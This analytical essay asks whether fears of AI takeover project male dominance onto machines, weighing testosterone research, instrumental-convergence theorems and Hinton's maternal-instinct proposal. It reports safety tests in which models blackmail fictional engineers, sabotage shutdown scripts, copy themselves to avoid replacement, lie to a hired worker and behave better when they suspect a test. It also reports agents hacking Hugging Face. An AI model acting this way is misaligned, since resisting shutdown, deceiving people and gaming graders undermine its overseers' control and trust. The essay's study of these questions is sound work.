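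In his 2019 essay, Pinker addresses the alignment problem with the example of an AI that floods a town because its job is to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume that people could be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that the AI could rearrange matter but not grasp what its users meant. He argues that choosing an action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an add-on to it.

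The part about understanding conflicts with his own principle. A good con artist understands other people's intentions very well but has no wish to fulfill them. An AI could know that the engineers wanted the town to stay dry, but this would affect its behavior only if it had the goal of doing what they wanted. Working out how to balance several goals takes intelligence, but it does not determine which goals the AI has.

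The part about testing is more promising, because it concerns engineers, whose habits anyone can observe. Pinker compares AI to table saws and space heaters, which became safer as engineers learned from accidents, and he notes that death rates in transportation and at work have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century. In 2015 he also expected engineers to have plenty of time, since progress in AI was then "hype-defyingly slow". Progress has since sped up, and engineers have not always kept up with it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the incident did not worry him, because the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and the fault lay with leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained them.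 If he is right, no agent in the incident had a drive to dominate. The incident was also the kind of lapse that Pinker thinks engineers' common sense would prevent.

### Testosterone and rank

The science behind Pinker's appeal to testosterone is less settled than it sounds. Researchers have argued for decades about how the hormone affects behavior, particularly in humans.

Robert Sapolsky, who studied wild baboons in East Africa, describes a 1983 encounter in *Testosterone is grossly misunderstood* (2026). A young male who wanted the top rank behaved much like a movie villain, flashing his eyebrows, baring his canines and slapping the ground. The alpha male stared at him for a moment and went back to grooming a female. Sapolsky found that secure alphas get into very few fights and typically have lower testosterone than the males who challenge them. He concludes that testosterone neither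 ensures dominance nor simply triggers aggression.

In April 2025 the magazine Aeon published *Does testosterone make men?*, an exchange between the psychologist Cordelia Fine and the evolutionary biologist Carole Hooven. Fine opens with a study of two offshore oil platforms. One worker recalled that in the 1980s the man in charge of a rig was the one who could outshout and intimidate all the others. In the early 1990s the company changed its policies to improve safety, and the men began to admit mistakes and talk about being afraid, without any hormonal treatment. Fine adds that decades of research have not found a clear link between testosterone exposure and physical aggression in humans.

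Hooven replies that a change in behavior does not show where the behavior came from. Small children in Japanese restaurants sit more quietly than American ones, but they are still small children. She asks why men are more violent than women in culture after culture, a difference that varies in size but rarely reverses. She answers that natural selection favored males who competed for mates, and that testosterone, much of it acting before birth, prepares male bodies and brains for this competition. Fine cites variation that seems too large for this account. In Tunisia and Suriname, adolescent boys fight other boys more than eight times as often as girls fight other girls, while in Tonga and Ghana the rates are equal.

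They agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both accept that culture strongly affects how men behave, and both deny that testosterone is the essence of being male. Either view fits the general point that humans want power because of their history, not their intelligence.

The disagreement between Hooven and Fine matters for machines. If Hooven is right, a computer lacks the main cause of men's greater aggression, because it has no hormones and no ancestors who fought over mates. Fine thinks men acquire much of their masculinity by readily absorbing their culture's many lessons in how to be a man. A language model trains on an enormous amount of that culture's writing, so on her account it could in principle pick up a domineering manner without testosterone, though this doesn't show that any model has. A skeptic who argues from the missing hormone is therefore assuming that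 Hooven is right, which is still disputed.

### Elephants, hyenas and bonobos

Zador and LeCun suggest that if humans had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might not associate intelligence with dominance. Female Asian elephants, they write, live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy or matriarch in charge, while males have looser social ties and often fight for dominance. Female orangutans do not seek dominance, and males occasionally fight over females. They conclude that seeking dominance correlates better with testosterone than with intelligence.

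Fieldwork in Sri Lanka supports the elephant example for Asian females, but among African savanna elephants, older females generally outrank younger ones, and the oldest often leads the family. Both kinds are about equally famous for their intelligence, so the comparison supports the view that intelligence can exist without hierarchy, but it doesn't show that females avoid hierarchy. The claim about males is sounder. Bull elephants periodically enter musth, a state in which their testosterone rises steeply and they become much more aggressive.

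Orangutans are also a weak example because they spend most of their time alone or with dependent young, which gives them few chances to form a hierarchy. Females do sometimes compete, and researchers on Borneo have recorded a young female, with a male's help, attacking an older one, who died of her wounds.

Some other species fit the pattern poorly. Female spotted hyenas outrank most males, and their cubs inherit rank from their mothers. Hooven herself lists hyenas, meerkats and naked mole rats among the animals whose females are often more aggressive than males, and she says that differences in testosterone do not clearly predict the difference in aggression in these species. She explains reversed sex roles in some birds by the tendency of the sex that invests less in the young to compete harder for mates. In the red-necked phalarope, a shorebird, males do nearly all the parenting, and the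 larger, brighter females fight over them.

Female bonobos further complicate Zador and LeCun's contrast between dominance and cooperation, which is drawn as though an intelligent species would specialize in one or the other. They are smaller than the males but often hold the highest ranks, largely because they cooperate to gain dominance, banding together against males who threaten them.

Dominance is not a male trait throughout the animal kingdom, although male mammals show it more often than females. Zador and LeCun are right that it doesn't require much intelligence, since even naked mole rats show it. But if evolution has produced the drive in both sexes, and by more than one hormonal route, the absence of testosterone is poor evidence that no other process could produce something similar. For a machine, the relevant question is whether its training rewards dominance.

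### Evidence of projection

The debunking step needs evidence about people, and the essays provide very little. Kielos-Marçal treats Musk's fear of a machine that would conquer everything as evidence that he is projecting, then uses the projection to explain the fear. To avoid this circularity, she would need independent evidence of Musk's motives and would have to show that they, rather than the arguments he has heard, led him to his view of AI. She may well be right about him, but the essay doesn't give readers enough evidence to tell.

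Later in the same piece, she writes that today's imaginary AI monsters are not motivated by desire or violence, but follow one abstract principle to a disastrous end and "don’t really intend to kill us". This hardly fits her theory, because it describes the machine that turns the world into paperclips much better than it describes a conquering billionaire. She could answer that cold, single-minded logic is patriarchal too. But then the theory covers imaginary machines whether or not they want to conquer, and it is hard to think of one that would count against it.

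The worry about alignment also has precedents that don't involve competition for rank. The mathematician Norbert Wiener compared a learning machine to a djinn that is not obliged to decide as its owner would have. Pinker quotes the passage and connects it with the stories of King Midas and the monkey's paw. In these stories the harm comes from a wish granted too literally, as when Midas starves because his food turns to gold.

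Sex alone cannot explain who worries, either. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The three men had worked on the same technology for decades, but as Forlini notes, LeCun is the only one who is not deeply concerned. A defender of the projection argument could say that men differ in how much they want power. That hypothesis is better because it can be tested. Researchers could use existing psychological questionnaires to measure the desire for status and control in a large group, then ask the same people what they expect advanced machines to do. If projection produces the fear, people who want power should be the most likely to expect machines to want it, and this should be true among women as well as men. Simply comparing men's and women's worries would be less informative, since the sexes differ in many other ways.

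Peter Boghossian, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose wrote *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary* as a hoax, to try to show that academic journals would accept this kind of argument too easily. They sent it to the journal Feminist Theory under the name of an invented scholar. By their own summary, its thesis is that straight white men fear being subordinated by AI as they have subordinated women and minorities, and that humanity should hand control to an AI programmed with "irrationalist" knowledge. They say that the reviewers asked only for a shorter paper in the journal's style, and the journal had not reached a decision when the hoax ended. An unfinished review at one journal is weak evidence about a whole field, and a parody does not refute the view it mocks. Kielos-Marçal argues in earnest that people fear machines will treat them as they have treated others, but her claim has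 about as much evidence behind it as the hoaxers' version.

### Capitalism as a rival explanation

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang explains the fear differently. He told an interviewer that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", specifically about how capitalism will use technology against people. Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, quote this remark and develop it in terms of class. If Chiang is right, they reason, a billionaire and a union member cannot have the same fear, because the billionaire is more likely to use the technology and the union member is more likely to have it used against them.

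Chiang's remark is plainly correct about many everyday fears of AI. In 2023 American actors and screenwriters went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI, and dockworkers struck in 2024 over automation. These workers were worried about their employers and had no need to project anything. But fear of losing a job to a machine is different from fear that machines will take control of everyone, including employers. Chiang's remark explains the second fear only if that fear is a disguised version of the first.

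Blix and Glimmer's account of companies explains where the takeover story came from better than Pinker's explanation does. They write that a chief executive who fails to produce the expected profit loses the job, and a company that lets its profits fall loses its market. This pressure acts on a company whether or not anyone inside it is greedy. A system that pursues one number and harms people as a side effect has much more in common with the paperclip machine than an alpha male does.

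The comparison with companies is less useful for dismissing the takeover story. If companies pursue profit past the point where the public wants them to stop, they are an example of what worried people describe, a system that does damage without malice because its goal was badly chosen. Employees can also refuse a company's orders and courts can fine it, so the comparison might even suggest that a machine would be harder to control.

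Malik (2024) offers another diagnosis in *Fear of democracy as fear of technology*. He argues that questions of democracy and social control are at the heart of the debate, and compares it with H. G. Wells's belief, a century ago, that an educated elite would have to save democracy from the common man. It is easier to propose something that the fear of AI is "really" about than to say what would show that one proposal is better than another.

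An experiment could separate Pinker's explanation from Chiang's. Researchers would describe a powerful AI system to randomly chosen groups, varying who owns it (a private company, a public agency or a workers' cooperative) and whether it seeks rank over people or resists shutdown only to finish an assigned task. If people worried much less about takeover when the owner wasn't a company, that would support Chiang's explanation. If ownership made little difference and only the system that seeks rank frightened people, that would support Pinker's. If the system that resists shutdown to finish its task worried people regardless of its owner, neither explanation would account for much of the fear.

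Even a clear result would need careful interpretation. People might trust a public agency more because they expect it to test the system properly, which would be a judgment about safety rather than a disguised feeling about capitalism. Interviews could help, since Blix and Glimmer's theory implies that owners and workers fear different things even when they repeat the same story. An interviewer could ask both groups what they think would happen.

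### Asking for a mechanism

The skeptics' best point is that predictions about a machine should not attribute a human motive to it without explaining what would produce that motive. This holds whether or not their opponents are projecting their own psychology. A person's evolutionary history, body and upbringing can each explain why she resents an insult or wants a promotion. Someone who expects resentment or ambition from a machine needs a different explanation.

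The rule excludes a good deal of bad reasoning about AI. One example is the prediction that a robot will take revenge for its servitude, if the only ground for it is that a human slave might want revenge. Another is an argument Pinker describes in his 2019 essay, that a more intelligent machine will domesticate or exterminate us because humans have done this to less intelligent animals. This infers what a machine would do from what humans did, without considering the machine's goals. Someone worried about AI can repair the argument, but only by explaining how training might produce a harmful goal, or why a harmless one would lead to the same result.

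Reassuring predictions have to meet the same standard, and LeCun's have not always met it. In Twitter posts that Harrison Dupré quotes in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he wrote that evolution gave humans "hardwired drives for dominance or submission", and that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". Some readers took this as a defense of social hierarchy. He replied that hierarchies undeniably exist, but that he did not believe in any natural hierarchical structure.

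The more important change is that LeCun now describes machines as having a drive to submit. In 2019 he and Zador argued only that machines would lack a drive for dominance, because nothing had given them one. By the same reasoning, they would lack a drive to submit unless someone built it in. A calculator has neither drive, and if a much more capable system also had neither, its makers could not count on it to stop when told to.

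In an August 2025 LinkedIn post, summarized in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun proposed "objective-driven AI", a design that limits a system to actions that serve the objectives people give it, subject to built-in guardrails. Two of these guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. Others would be much more specific, such as a rule against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. This is at least a mechanism engineers can try to build. The knife rule looks feasible, since a robot can measure how close its arm is to a person. Nobody has a comparable measure of empathy, and a system that optimized a poor substitute could fail like the one that turned its Lego brick upside down.

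LeCun often compares the future relationship between people and AI to an office. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he expects AI to work like a staff of research assistants who may be better scientists than their employers, and he is confident that "we will still be their boss". Kielos-Marçal's complaint that the patriarchal imagination can picture AI only as a servant or a master applies here to a skeptic. The comparison is also strange coming from someone who warned against confusing machines with primates, because an office is a primate hierarchy. A manager can lead people who are smarter than she is because they need their salaries, respect their contracts and mostly want the work to go well. Software has none of these reasons to cooperate unless its makers find a way to supply an equivalent.

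## Would a machine need a drive to dominate in order to seek power?

A machine would not need a drive to dominate in order to seek power, because power is useful for many other purposes. This is the main reply to the projection argument. Fairly simple mathematics supports it, but does not establish that the machines engineers actually train will seek power. In tests, real models have resisted shutdown and blackmailed fictional employers, but a drive to dominate is the explanation that fits these results worst.

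### Power as a means

Suppose a parent runs for the school board to get the broken heating fixed, and her neighbor runs because he likes being in charge. Their campaigns may look much the same, but if the current board fixes the heating, the parent can drop out and the neighbor has no reason to. The projection argument treats the fear of AI takeover as a fear of machines like the neighbor. Most people who worry about takeover are describing machines like the parent, which would seek power to get something else, though the machines may want something much stranger than heating and may never finish getting it.

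The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described such a machine in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), seven years before Pinker wrote about alpha males. His example was a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being switched off, copy itself onto other computers, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do so because more computers would let it examine more moves, and it could not win games while switched off. The word "drives" is a little misleading here, because he meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. He derived them from how a machine would plan to reach its goals, without assuming any desire for control.

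Bostrom later listed means that he expected very different agents to share: staying in operation, keeping their current goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and gathering resources. Tarsney suggests that most of these are forms of power, because an agent that is running, well supplied and well informed can do more to get whatever it wants. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats. Human beings might be threats, and their bodies are made of physical resources.

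In his version, Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the medical literature, and within weeks it has given tumors to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The system exercises enormous power over people without any drive to dominate them.

### Pinker's answers to Aaronson

Pinker discussed these scenarios in June 2022 with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes the exchange and Pinker's remark about an "alpha-male lust for domination". Pinker comes closest to answering instrumental convergence right after that remark, when he complains that theorists' standard scenario gives a future AI some "preposterously generic single goal", such as curing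 cancer, and that they then fret about the collateral damage.

The complaint builds on his view that intelligence does not supply its own goals. "A goal", he says, is shorthand for several competing goals, as comfort, curiosity, status and the well-being of loved ones compete in humans. Engineers would have to build in each machine's goals, so he concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He also concludes that the future holds better and better gadgets but no all-purpose superintelligence. He accepts that AI is dangerous in other ways, since it may put people out of work, sort them unfairly or help someone deceive them.

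Aaronson's reply addresses superintelligence but not dominance. He imagines a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster, then adds sped-up copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker. Pinker answers that physics would still have to wait for the particle accelerators, and that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to world affairs, where he recommended a world government. The following month, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker compares superintelligence to a superpower, arguing that steroids increase strength and speed but nobody can scale them up to get Superman. Aaronson replies that people can regard smartphones as mere tools only because people can still do so many things that smartphones can't.

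Both men's arguments about superintelligence bear on whether a machine would succeed in gaining power, but they don't settle whether it would have a reason to seek it. Pinker's point about competing goals is more relevant to that question. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly objects that convergence scenarios treat an agent as an optimizer with one overriding goal that determines everything else. It argues that holding many values keeps an intelligence balanced and adaptable, so a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of them.

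Adding goals does not by itself remove a robot's reason to avoid being switched off. A robot that wants to fetch coffee, water the plants and sweep the floor can do none of these once it is off, so it has three reasons to stay on where Russell's robot had one. A particular goal would help, such as respect for the wishes of the person reaching for the switch, if it outweighed the others. By Pinker's own account, somebody would have to build that in.

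### A worked example

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used mathematics to investigate whether the worry that machines would seek power depends on attributing human traits to them, as LeCun, Zador and Pinker suspected. A small example along the same lines needs only arithmetic.

An agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome called "off", or stay on and choose among three others, A, B and C. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so each of the four outcomes gets a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. (Continuity rules out ties.) The agent knows its own rewards and chooses the outcome with the highest one.

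There are 24 ways to match four different rewards to four outcomes, all equally likely. Six of them assign the highest reward to "off". The other 18 assign it to A, B or C, and the agent stays on to get it. Staying on is therefore best with probability 18/24, or 3/4. With n outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the probability is n/(n + 1), so with 99 outcomes it is 99/100.

The example does not assume a drive to dominate. The agents have no rivals to outrank and no fear of death. A quarter of them prefer being off to any other option, so they switch themselves off. The rest stay on only because they have to be running to do what they like best.

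Turner and colleagues prove a more general result about an agent that moves through a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the best total reward the agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much weight the agent gives to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the small example, if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that shuts down can expect 1/2, while one that stays on and takes the best of three rewards can expect 3/4, so staying on gives it more power in this sense.

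The proof takes any assignment of rewards that makes "off" the best outcome and swaps the rewards for "off" and A, which makes staying on best. Each assignment that favors shutdown therefore has a partner that favors staying on, so the assignments that favor shutdown can never be in the majority. The same argument works whenever the options that follow one action contain a relabeled copy of the options that follow another, as long as the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment. The result also depends on how much the agent values later rewards, because an agent that cares only about its next reward gains nothing from having more options later.

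An agent usually can't leave the shutdown state, so for most goals a patient agent does best to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the maze and ghosts stay the same but arbitrary rewards replace the scoring, the best strategy will usually still be to avoid the ghosts, because a dead Pac-Man can't go anywhere. Their theory also applies to behaviour unrelated to alpha-male dominance. It suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer possibilities than a whole one.

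The result in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" covers agents that act perfectly in a fully visible environment, which trained systems rarely do. Turner later extended the argument to several kinds of imperfect decision-maker, including agents that settle for a good enough outcome. The more alarming step, from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at everyone else's expense, is a conjecture. Turner and his colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others.

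### Trained goals are not random draws

The 3/4 estimate is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals. Engineers know quite a lot about them because they chose the training, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. A company that spends months training a model to stop when asked is trying to put the highest reward on "off". A company that rewards its model only for finishing tasks may unintentionally do the opposite, and its model could be more likely to stay on than in the example.

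Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) directly attacks this kind of theorem, and the later version of his critique develops the objection about random goals. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her and would hate to rob her. He could also blackmail her, murder her, or do many other terrible things, so most ways of shuffling his values among these acts would make him a criminal. It does not follow that he is decent by luck, because his upbringing did not choose his values by shuffling them, and a reasonably good training process would not choose a machine's that way either.

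Thorstad also uses the same counting to reach the opposite result, by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things like counting sheep. If the agent in the small example has nine dreams to choose from, the best of its twelve outcomes will be a dream with probability 9/12. This is the same 3/4 as before, but it now favors entering Dreamland. If agents would behave like this, engineers have an easy fix. If sensible agents would instead treat all the dreams as much the same, counting outcomes is not a good guide to what they would do.

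His distinction between finding power useful and pursuing it to the point of catastrophe also applies to the theorem. An agent could seek power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, to save the whales, and it could avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity.

Gallow accepts the assumption of random goals for his imaginary superintelligence, Sia, but still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. When Sia faces a single choice between two acts, with no later decisions to make, her random desires are equally likely to favor either act, whatever the acts are. If she wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources and inventing new technology would delay the delivery. Resources may be useful to her but not worth the trouble of getting.

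This is consistent with the 3/4, which assumes that the agent gets to choose again after staying on. If the roll of a die decided whether staying on led to A, B or C, the agent would compare "off" with an average of the three, and the odds would return to one half as long as the rewards were spread symmetrically around their mean. Gallow agrees that Sia will lean toward acts that leave her more choices later. In his example, she can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's, and she will probably wait because her favorite prize is unlikely to be today's.

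Gallow also finds a bias toward acts that leave less to chance and a bias toward preserving an agent's present desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the second, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement. A novel and disruptive machine might even make the future less predictable by staying alive. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

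The critics have the stronger case on prediction. But the theorem is still a good answer to Pinker, Zador and LeCun, who argued that a machine without an evolved lust for power would have no reason to seek it. A goal that is easier to reach while the machine is running is reason enough. Whether a particular machine has such a goal, and scruples strong enough to restrain it, depends on its training.

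To illustrate his hopes for machine scruples, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumors. It refused and gave the correct moral reasons. This shows that modern systems can understand an instruction better than Russell's imaginary one did. But the test only asked a question about ethics, and people who answer such questions well do not always behave well when they have something to lose. Researchers have tried to put models in situations where they do have something to lose.

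### Could training breed selfishness?

Machines could also come to seek power through something like evolution. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) describes an argument for this by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. AI systems differ from one another, new versions inherit from old ones, and the successful ones survive in the market. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies will therefore favor systems that are deceptive, power-seeking and morally weak. If he is right, LeCun's reassurance that machines did not evolve no longer holds.

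Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that the three conditions hold but deny that selection has to produce selfishness. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally, yet most are friendly because breeders remove the ones that bite. They argue that AI systems are domesticated too, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Customers mostly want harmless products, and air travel became safer under fierce competition. An army may want a killer robot, but not one that turns on its owners. Boudry does agree with Hendrycks that machines left to compete and reproduce without human control might well evolve a lust for dominance.

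The comparison with dogs is good, but Boudry passes over a warning in it. He quotes Darwin's remark that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters". AI trainers, too, select for what they can observe. If they reward good behavior that a grader can see, they may get a model that always behaves well or one that behaves well only for graders, and both would earn the same rewards.

### Shutdown and blackmail tests

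When a model resists shutdown in a test, at least four explanations are possible. It may value control for its own sake, reason that it needs to keep running to finish a job, imitate people or fictional robots from its training text, or do what was rewarded in training. To find a dominance drive, a researcher would look for a model that takes authority that is useless for its task. The best-known tests do not include that choice, but they help separate the other explanations.

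In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* examined two popular anecdotes. In one, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari likes to tell, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites, and lied that it had a vision impairment. The transcripts show that researchers had told it to hire someone, supplied an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. The model did come up with the lie itself. The essay attributes the lie to the many complaints about captchas by people with impaired vision in the model's training text. On this explanation, the model was imitating what those people had written.

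Hinton told the other anecdote to a London audience in July 2025. He said that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers meant to replace it, and that it really did not want them to shut it down. Quanta Magazine traces the story to tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI. The researchers had instructed the model to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email explaining that the company no longer wanted that goal and so was replacing the model. The email also spelled out how the model might copy itself.

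In the quoted prompt, a human told the chatbot to care about renewable energy. The chatbot, with a good deal of help from the email, treated staying in operation as a way to serve that goal. The essay's conclusion that a human told it to care about being shut down is therefore not quite right. The test is fairly good evidence that a language model can carry out the kind of reasoning Omohundro described, but poor evidence for a survival instinct. The extreme wording limits what the test shows about ordinary use.

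Hinton defended his view to the magazine by saying that any intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realize that it must survive to achieve them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people do not work like this, since someone who goes to get a cup of coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the world's resources. She is right about people, but they also care about friends, laws and getting home for dinner, so her example doesn't show what an agent without those concerns would do. Mitchell herself warned that a system with access to a bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

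The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo raised the deepest objection to the essay. He thinks a system can care about survival only if it has something like a body, whose parts depend on one another and break down unless the system maintains them. For such a being, survival comes before any task. A robot of this kind might ask to postpone a job until tomorrow because it was overheating. Language models have nothing comparable, since what they write doesn't affect whether they continue to exist. This may be a good theory of caring, but a chess program protects its king without caring about it, and its opponent still has to deal with the defense.

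The blackmail tests of 2025 relied less on extreme instructions. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to the company's email. From the emails, the model could learn that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail and accepting replacement, and noted that the model preferred milder methods, such as pleading with managers, when they were available. Even when it read that the replacement shared its values and was more capable, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs.

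That detail is hard to explain on purely instrumental grounds. A successor with the same values would carry on the same work, probably better, just as the school board's repair gives the parent what she wanted. A model whose only goal was the work should have had no reason to resist being replaced. It may have treated the email as unreliable, or it may have picked up the idea from its training text that characters in its position fight to survive. The result also gives little support to the dominance explanation, because the model did not ask for a promotion or for authority over anyone.

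In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues then ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. If it had merely been playing along with an obvious story, it should have blackmailed more often when it recognized the story. Its better behavior when it suspected a test is closer to what one would expect from a model that had learned to satisfy graders.

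Palisade Research, another group that tests AI systems, used a more ordinary scenario. Its researchers gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. Although the researchers had told the models to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. It did so more often when the researchers left that instruction out.

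Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but not which instruction took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda specified in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested, including o3.

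Palisade replied with a much larger study, of more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage, but some models still sabotaged the mechanism when explicitly told not to, up to 97 percent of the time. The models resisted more when the instruction came in the system prompt, where a company normally puts its standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

Confusion therefore explains part of the result, but probably not all of it. The sensitivity to wording fits a model that is trying to complete its task, or one that training has rewarded for completing tasks regardless of obstacles. A drive to gain control for its own sake should have made the model much less sensitive to how the researchers phrased the request. The scenario also offered no rank to gain, and sabotage only let the model do a few more math problems.

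### Pleasing the grader

Most of these tests cannot distinguish a model whose goal is to finish its task from one whose goal is a high score, because finishing the task is normally how a model gets a high score. In much simpler systems, the two goals have visibly diverged. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants.

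Another of his examples suggests how something like a dominance drive could arise. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. If gaining control helped a model in enough of its training tasks, the model could in principle come to value control for its own sake, and would then seek it even where it was useless.

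Thorstad, however, points out that many of these examples depend on very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of situations, and he notes that no known case comes close to the failure a takeover would require.

A language model that had learned to please its grader would behave more like a student who has worked out what the examiner likes than like the alpha male of Pinker's essay. In everyday use it would probably seem obliging. Problems would arise if the grader's preferences diverged from the user's interests, or if the model became capable enough to interfere with the grading. Taking control of the grader would then be an effective way to get good marks, and a machine could do it without any desire to dominate.

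## Should AI be given maternal instincts?

An AI with a lasting concern for people would be much safer than one without it, but nobody knows how to build such a concern, and calling it maternal doesn't help. Hinton's comparison with motherhood raises the good question of how people could be safe among machines they can no longer command. But motherhood is a less reassuring model than he suggests, because mothers' care depends on circumstances and their babies do not control them.

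### Hinton's proposal

Hinton presented the idea on August 12, 2025, at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. According to Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*, he began by claiming that smart AI agents will quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, an idea known as instrumental convergence. He rejected the plan of keeping machines submissive, arguing that they will be much smarter than people and will find ways around any restriction. He said they might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He concluded that people need an example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and that he knows of only one, "a mother being controlled by her baby".

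The threat in this argument has no gender. Hinton's machine does not want control because it resembles an alpha male, and the tiger cub to which he often compares AI could be of either sex. Only the remedy is gendered, and not all the time. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he told the conference, and a father can parent. The phrase "traditional femininity" comes from Rogelberg, who used it in Fortune to explain what he meant. (He did make a joke about men at Ai4, when he asked whether anyone wanted the world run by "200-year-old white men", but he was talking about human immortality.)

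Hinton has repeated the proposal many times since. In an interview that Zhao (2025) published as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said he had held the view for only a few months. He said that evolution put enormous effort into maternal instincts, that hormones reward a mother for nurturing, and that she cannot tolerate the sound of her baby crying. He added that she wants the best for her child whatever its abilities. He expected technology executives to dislike a plan in which they are the babies.

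In Toronto in the spring of 2026, Hinton stated the aim without the maternal metaphor: "We need to make them care more about us than they do about themselves." BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports that one of his slides described such an AI as wanting people to realize "their full but rather limited potential". Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but he told the audience that more powerful AI was inevitable and called the maternal proposal "the best I can do here, so far". A few weeks later he made the case again in New York, where, as TechNews reports in *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026), he ranked AI with the revolutions of Copernicus and Darwin.

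On October 20, 2026, Geoffrey Hinton spoke at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he offered a choice between an obedient assistant and something like a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby. He also asked whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last once a system could change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. In an interview at the festival, he said that people should make AI systems "so they really care about us", and that otherwise "we're toast".

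### Does a baby control its mother?

A baby has a great deal of influence over its mother but very little control. Its crying can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and whether it gets its vaccinations, and she takes away a coin it tries to swallow. The baby is safe because she wants it to be, and when its wishes conflict with her idea of what is good for it, she usually wins.

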